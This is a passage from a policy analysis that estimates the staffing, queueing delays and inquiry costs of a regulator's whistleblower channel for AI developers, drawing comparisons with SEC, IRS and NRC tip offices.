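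Five hundred tips a year is probably a high guess if they come only from insiders. Staff at companies that use NAVEX's hotlines make about 1.5 internal reports a year per 100 employees. At that rate, 500 reports would require about 33,000 employees, and many of the reports would be about how managers treat staff. The guess could easily be too low if the channel also accepted tips from the public.

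The next table shows how many people each office would need if one input doubled and the others stayed the same.

| Input doubled | Open channel, 15,000 tips | Insider channel, 500 tips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 15 |
| Time for a first reading | 60 | 15 |
| Time for a closer look | 65 | 16 |
| Time for a full investigation | 95 | 28 |
| Share of tips fully investigated | 95 | 28 |
| Number of tips, if staff drop all the extra ones at first reading | 60 | 15 |
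| Number of tips, if the mix stays the same | 110 | 30 |

Staffing needs depend far more on investigations than on reading tips. An AI tool that did all the first reading would reduce the staff needed in the open channel from 55 to 50, and would save almost nobody in the insider channel. Doubling the volume of tips with obvious junk would add only five people. If the junk were polished enough that a tenth of it needed a closer look, it would add 15.

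The average of 400 hours per investigation is the least certain input, because checking an allegation can take from minutes to months. If investigations took 1,000 hours on average, the insider channel would need 35 people instead of 15.

### What existing offices manage

The SEC splits the work between two offices, as the SEC (2024) explained in a letter to Senator Grassley. The Office of Market Intelligence triages all incoming tips, complaints and referrals. It processed more than 40,000 submissions in fiscal 2023, and in April 2024 it had 42 permanent staff, including 22 attorneys. The Office of the Whistleblower had 24 staff, who mostly assess claims for rewards.

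If each of the 42 people in the triage office spent 1,500 hours a year on triage, they would have about 1.6 hours per submission. The first two stages of the estimate above take an average of 1.5 hours per tip, so the assumptions for those stages look realistic. The SEC's true figure is lower because the 42 include managers and six IT specialists. The rest of the Enforcement Division and the SEC's examiners carry out the investigations.

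Deciding who gets a reward takes much more work per case. The whistleblower office's 24 staff supported 214 final orders in fiscal 2023, or about nine each. For each claim, its attorneys collect declarations from the investigators who worked on the case, write a recommendation and answer any objections from the claimant. Final orders fell from 315 in fiscal 2021 to 214 in fiscal 2023, while the number of cases in which people could claim a reward rose from 148 to 201. A backlog built up, and the program's first head, now at Phillips & Cohen, says the SEC made progress on it in fiscal 2025 by denying claims without merit. An AI tip channel that paid no rewards wouldn't need an office like this.

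The whistleblower office also returned more than 3,500 phone calls in fiscal 2023, most of them within three business days. Callers often asked how to submit a tip, whether the SEC would keep their name confidential, or whether they had the right agency. If each call took half an hour, the calls would take about 1,750 hours, or a little over one person's working year. A phone line would let an AI regulator turn away off-subject tips before anyone had written them, and it would take little staff time.

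The US tax authority, the IRS, has far more staff per tip. Its Whistleblower Office grew from 49 to 84 employees in fiscal 2024 and received 5,660 submissions, according to the IRS's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Part of the growth came from a team that moved from another division. The report was still the latest on the IRS website in August 2026, but the staff figure may be out of date because the IRS as a whole lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters.

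| Office | Main task | Staff | Yearly volume | Volume per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Office of Market Intelligence | Triage | 42 | Over 40,000 submissions | About 950 |
| SEC Office of the Whistleblower | Reward claims | 24 | 214 final orders | About 9 |
| IRS Whistleblower Office | Intake, tracking and rewards | 84 | 5,660 submissions | About 67 |

The IRS office has 14 times as many staff per tip as the SEC's triage office, at least partly because it does more with each one. It follows each claim through audit, appeal and collection, calculates the reward, and notifies the whistleblower along the way (it sent 5,646 notices in fiscal 2024). At the IRS's ratio, an agency with 15,000 tips would need over 220 people, not counting investigators. The service a regulator promises to people who send tips can therefore affect its staffing as much as the number of tips does.

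Some of that service goes to people whose information the IRS has already rejected. The office says dealing with their repeat claims costs far more than the information is worth. Some people have filed hundreds of claims based entirely on public information, and the IRS answers each one. Claimants can also challenge a rejection in the Tax Court, so the office has to keep records good enough to defend its decision there. If a legislature let AI tipsters appeal whenever an agency dropped a tip, the agency would have the same work.

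A quick first response is weak evidence that an office picks the right tips. The IRS office processed new submissions in 14 days on average, but TIGTA (2025) found that the office doesn't record all the data needed to tell whether it refers the most promising claims to auditors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) allegation program is closer in size to an AI insider channel. It received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. In June 2026, about 80 allegations from outside the agency about operating reactors were still open, based on site-by-site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

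When an office closes cases as fast as they arrive, the number of open cases equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average time a case stays open. If 260 allegations arrived each year and 80 were open, the average would be just under four months. The average for reactors is probably longer, because some of the 260 allegations concern radioactive materials instead.

The SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency's staff and contractors, also runs a small complaint channel. It received 349 complaints in the six months to March 2026, opened 15 cases and closed 9, according to the SEC OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. If all 15 cases came from those complaints, about 4 percent led to an investigation. The AI insider channel would need about seven people at that rate. The number of open cases rose from 26 to 32, though 19 of the 32 were waiting for prosecutors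 or courts.

The Labor Department's whistleblower investigators decide whether an employer punished someone for reporting, and usually don't need to decide whether the report was correct. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a worker can go to federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, so part of any backlog can move to the courts. An AI regulator that took on retaliation claims would need more staff than the estimate includes.

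### Why delays grow so quickly

An office with exactly enough staff for its average workload will fall further and further behind. Tips arrive unevenly, and staff can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If they have little spare time, they will still be clearing one surge when the next arrives.

In the simplest textbook model of a queue, tips arrive at random, one team handles them in order, and some take much longer than others. The average wait before the team starts on a tip is:

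*average handling time × share of time the team is busy ÷ share of time it is free*

If a tip takes one day to handle on average, the waits are:

| Share of time the team is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 days |

Raising the load from 50 to 80 percent of capacity adds three days to the wait, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds 80 days. An office where several people work in parallel has shorter waits at the same load, but they rise just as suddenly near full capacity.

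A modest change in staff or tip volume can therefore have a large effect on waiting time. Outten & Golden report that the SEC's headcount fell by 17 percent in fiscal 2025 while whistleblower tips rose by 8 percent, which means about 30 percent more tips per employee. The same change would take a team from being busy 75 percent of the time to about 98 percent, and the average wait in the model would rise from three days to more than a month.

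Closures are worse. The federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the SEC OIG had so few people working that it processed some complaints in batches. Suppose an office that is normally busy 90 percent of the time closes for 43 days while tips keep arriving at the usual rate. It reopens with about 39 days' worth of work waiting and can spend only 10 percent of its time on that backlog, because new tips take up the rest. It would need more than a year to catch up.

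A regulator can protect urgent tips from these delays by handling them first. Suppose the team is busy 95 percent of the time and one tip in twenty is urgent. If the team takes tips in order of arrival, an urgent one waits 19 days like any other. If it always takes urgent tips next, they wait about one day and the others wait about 20. The others wait only about a day longer because so few tips get priority. If half of all tips got priority, those would wait about two days and the rest about 36.

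Staff therefore can't let senders decide what is urgent, because a competitor hoping to delay a launch would always mark its tips urgent. The test should depend on facts that staff can check quickly, such as an announced release date, or on a specific claim that someone is about to delete records. Urgent tips also arrive at weekends. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes nearly six employees working 1,500 hours a year each, which is too many for an office of 15. A small regulator would need an on-call rota.

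Legal deadlines help less than they seem to. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. Ganz and Koch recommend similar limits for AI whistleblowing channels, arguing that potential whistleblowers otherwise tend to assume that nothing will happen. But an automatic email can meet the seven-day limit, and a three-month limit does not help an insider worried about a release that is days away. An overloaded agency might also meet the limits by closing difficult tips early.

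### Who would do the work today

| Authority | Role | Access to company records |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Receives insiders' reports under SB 53 and enforces the law | Can serve investigative subpoenas |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and developers' summaries of their risk assessments | Developers must send it what SB 53 lists |
| EU AI Office | Receives reports through its anonymous tool and helps enforce the AI Act | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers that refuse |
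| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models; SB 53 doesn't name it as a recipient of tips | Was set up to work by agreement with developers |

The differences between these powers affect staffing. An office that relies on a developer's cooperation can't finish many investigations, however many people it employs. A subpoena doesn't guarantee quick answers either, judging by California's complaint about OpenAI's response to one. Disputes over documents add to the hours per investigation, one of the inputs that most affect the estimate.

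An authority's total headcount is a poor guide to how many tips it can handle. The SEC had 3,950 full-time-equivalent employees in March 2026, according to the SEC OIG. Its triage office had 42 when the SEC wrote to Grassley two years earlier, which is about 1% of that total. At the same ratio, an AI authority with 200 employees would have two people sorting tips.

Those people would also need to understand training records. Ganz and Koch say that agencies must have technical AI expertise or "ready access" to it, and ready access may be more realistic. They cite self-reported data showing median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic. Paying 15 people that much would cost a regulator over $8 million a year. It could instead employ two or three engineers and leave lawyers and ordinary investigators the work that doesn't require one, such as comparing the date of an incident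 with the date of a report. It could also hire outside experts by the day, but many of them will have worked for the company under investigation or one of its rivals.

California's first annual report on insiders' tips, due from January 2027, could provide data to replace some of these assumptions. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish the number of cases they receive, the outcomes and the time they take. For planning, it would be even more useful to know how many tips led to a full investigation and how many staff hours each investigation took.

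### The case for spending more

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office have ample staff and funding. They argue that if an agency fails to act on true tips, insiders will expect less from reporting and send fewer good tips. They consider the SEC a warning, citing Alexander Platt's account of a team of 30 to 50 employees who receive tens of thousands of tips a year.

The SEC's figure of 42 fits that range. Whether 42 people are too few depends on what they are supposed to do. An hour and a half is more than enough to recognise a copy of an earlier complaint, but far too little to test Harry Markopolos's 30 warning signs about Madoff. An average can't show whether staff save their time for complaints like his.

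Beri and Baker's cases offer some support for the link between processing and reporting. In at least 12 of the 30 cases (40 percent), the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. The evidence was unclear in 13 others, so the share could be as high as 83 percent. But all 30 people reported, so the cases can't show how many others stayed silent because of the same doubt.

The cases also provide no evidence about how many staff an office needs. Beri and Baker write that they studied only how to attract tips, not how to process them. Their sample of successful whistleblowers contains none of the duplicate and mistaken tips that fill a real queue. Their recommendation doesn't include a ratio of staff to tips.

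Even so, another part of their argument holds only if the office has enough staff. They see little danger in the false tips that rewards attract, because compliance depends on how often false tips succeed, and existing offices already sift through thousands of unhelpful ones. But in the screening example, tripling the volume with bad tips cut the number of true tips investigators reached from 45 to 19, although no company was punished unfairly.

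Delay may also do more harm in AI than in the cases studied. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so an agency that took four months to open a tip could still have stopped most of the harm. A developer can train and release a model in less than four months.

### What a mistaken inquiry costs the developer

A bad referral takes up the developer's time and money as well as the agency's. Suppose an agency demands a year of training logs because of a mistaken tip. Six engineers spend two weeks finding and explaining the records, and outside lawyers spend 300 hours reviewing them. An engineer's time costs about $280 an hour at the pay Ganz and Koch cite. If the lawyers charge $1,000 an hour, the inquiry costs the developer about $430,000. If managers also postpone a release until the inquiry ends, the developer could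 lose far more in sales.

The original screen passed 95 bad tips. If each led to an inquiry like this, developers would spend about $41 million in total. The agency could instead start by asking for one record, which would take an engineer four hours to find and a lawyer ten hours to review, at a cost of about $11,000 per tip. If this check cleared up four out of five of the mistaken tips, the total would fall to about $9 million, and investigators would have 76 fewer cases.

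An agency can often begin checking a tip without contacting the developer. Its staff can compare the tip with the developer's published reports and any earlier filings, and they can question the sender. If an engineer reports an undeclared training run, for example, staff can ask for the name of the job and whether she has seen its settings file. If she hasn't, they should request that file.

A request for records can reveal that someone has talked, particularly if few people knew about the run. The regulator could make such requests routine, following Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice to weaken the link between reports and interventions. Suppose it asks ten developers for the settings and job logs of their three largest runs every quarter. At two hours per set, staff could read all 120 sets a year in 240 hours, less than the time for one full investigation. When a tip arrives, the regulator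 may already have the file. The developer can't tell which file prompted a closer look, and outsiders have no reason to think the developer is under suspicion.

The regulator would need legal authority to make these routine requests, which differs from the power to subpoena a company it suspects. A dishonest developer could also leave a run off its list. An insider's tip about that run would then be especially valuable, because the omission would itself be evidence.

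Training records contain trade secrets, so the check has to protect the developer too. Officials could read a file on the developer's premises and take away only the answer to a specific question, such as whether the run used 8-bit numbers. That works for a settings file but not for months of internal messages, which investigators may need to copy and search.

Keeping the check confidential also limits what an agency can tell the person who sent the tip. The IRS has struggled with this for years. Whistleblowers who contest a reward decision can see parts of the accused taxpayer's file, and the tax code doesn't forbid them from sharing what they read. The taxpayer typically doesn't know they have seen it. An AI regulator could tell the engineer that the records didn't support her report without telling her how many operations the run used. But if she still disagreed, she would have no way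 to show where the official had gone wrong.
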